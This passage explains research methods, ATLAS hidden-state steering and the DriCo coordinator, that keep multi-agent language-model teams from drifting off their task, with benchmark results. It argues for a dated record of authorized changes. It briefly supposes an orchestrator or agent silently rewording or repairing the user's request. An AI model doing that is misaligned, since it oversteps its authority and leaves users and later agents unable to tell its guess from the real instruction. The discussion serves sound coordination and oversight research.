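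### Steering the model or the team

A more technical approach changes the model's internal activity while it writes. *Drift No More* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called ATLAS. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. ATLAS is designed to keep these hidden states close to the ones the task description produces.

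It starts by passing three texts through the model: the task description, the agent's role and the current state of the team's work. From the hidden states at one layer, it extracts the main directions associated with each text. It then combines them into a matrix K, which gives extra weight to directions that the texts share. The coherence of a hidden state h is

C(h) = hᵀKh / ‖h‖²,

which is high when h points mostly along those directions. While the agent writes, ATLAS replaces h with (I + αK)h, where I is the identity matrix and α controls the strength. This stretches h along the chosen directions by at most 15%.

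For example, suppose h has only two dimensions and K contains only the first, with weight 1. If h = (3, 4), its coherence is 9/25, or 0.36. Increasing the first number by 15% gives (3.45, 4), and the coherence rises to about 0.43. After each turn, ATLAS also updates the directions for the state of the work, so that old information gradually fades.

The measure seems to track drift. In 14,832 turns from conversations among ten Qwen3-8B agents, alignment with the three texts averaged about 0.80 in turns that a language model labeled coherent and about 0.43 in turns it labeled as drifted. Human reviewers agreed with these labels on 89.5% of a sample of 200 turns.

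The steering itself accounts for only 2 points of ATLAS's 4.8-point lead on EverMemBench, which asks questions about long group conversations. A team of twelve agents scored 54.1% with ATLAS, 52.1% with ATLAS without the steering, and 49.3% with the best alternative. The rest of the lead comes from ATLAS's other components, such as an agent that monitors the others. Steering towards the task description alone lowered the score to 46.8%, which is worse than no steering.

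ATLAS needs to read and change hidden states, so it works with open-weight models but not with models available only through an ordinary API. It can bring back an agent that strays from its description, but it can't repair a description that has changed. If the orchestrator has written "film" where the user meant a book, ATLAS will pull the executor back towards looking for a film.

*Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective*, by Park, Kang and Kwon, presents DriCo, a system for reducing "coordination drift", in which agents that each see only part of the situation gradually stop working well together. A coordinator collects what each agent sees and plans to do, writes a shared summary and assigns roles. It also checks for conflicting plans, duplicated plans and agents stuck in loops. If these problems pass a threshold, it revises the summary and asks the affected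 agents to plan again. During training, the coordinator learns to prefer summaries that lead to fewer such problems.

*DriCo* (2026) tests its method in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. According to the project page, agents based on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 55% of the time in a kitchen where they had to cooperate, and made 70% of the required progress on average. Both figures were the highest in the comparison. Removing the shared summary hurt performance more than removing either the interventions or the training.

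Training DriCo requires a model that developers can fine-tune, but the shared summary is ordinary text that any model could read. The summary gives every agent the same account of the task, including any mistakes in it. If the coordinator writes "onion soup" when the order was for tomato soup, the agents can cook onion soup without any conflicts, duplicates or loops, and DriCo's measure would show no drift.

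### When the original is wrong or out of date

These methods all keep agents close to a reference, such as the user's words, a set of tests or a shared summary. They can't help if the reference is wrong, as with Erdős problem 75, where the source paper left out a condition. An agent that finds something odd in a request should therefore raise it with someone who can correct the request. If it silently repairs the text, later agents can't tell its guess from the user's instruction.

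A correct original request can also become outdated. Suppose the teacher decides that repeated scores should count. The original request and the test that expects 90, 85 and 80 are now both wrong, and agents that strictly followed either would reject the right program. StateForge addresses this in conversations by keeping a list of current requirements, and ATLAS can replace its task directions when the objective changes. Without that feature, ATLAS's score fell by 2.9 points.

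The safest reference for a team of agents is the original request together with a dated record of each authorized change. Whoever maintains the tests can update them from that record, and agents already working can learn what has changed. An orchestrator's rewording shouldn't enter the record as a change, however sensible it seems, unless the user has authorized the orchestrator to change the task.

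The record also needs to include who may change each requirement, because the user can't change all of them. In the vendor example, the user can choose a different vendor or move the deadline, but only the security reviewers can approve sharing the summary.
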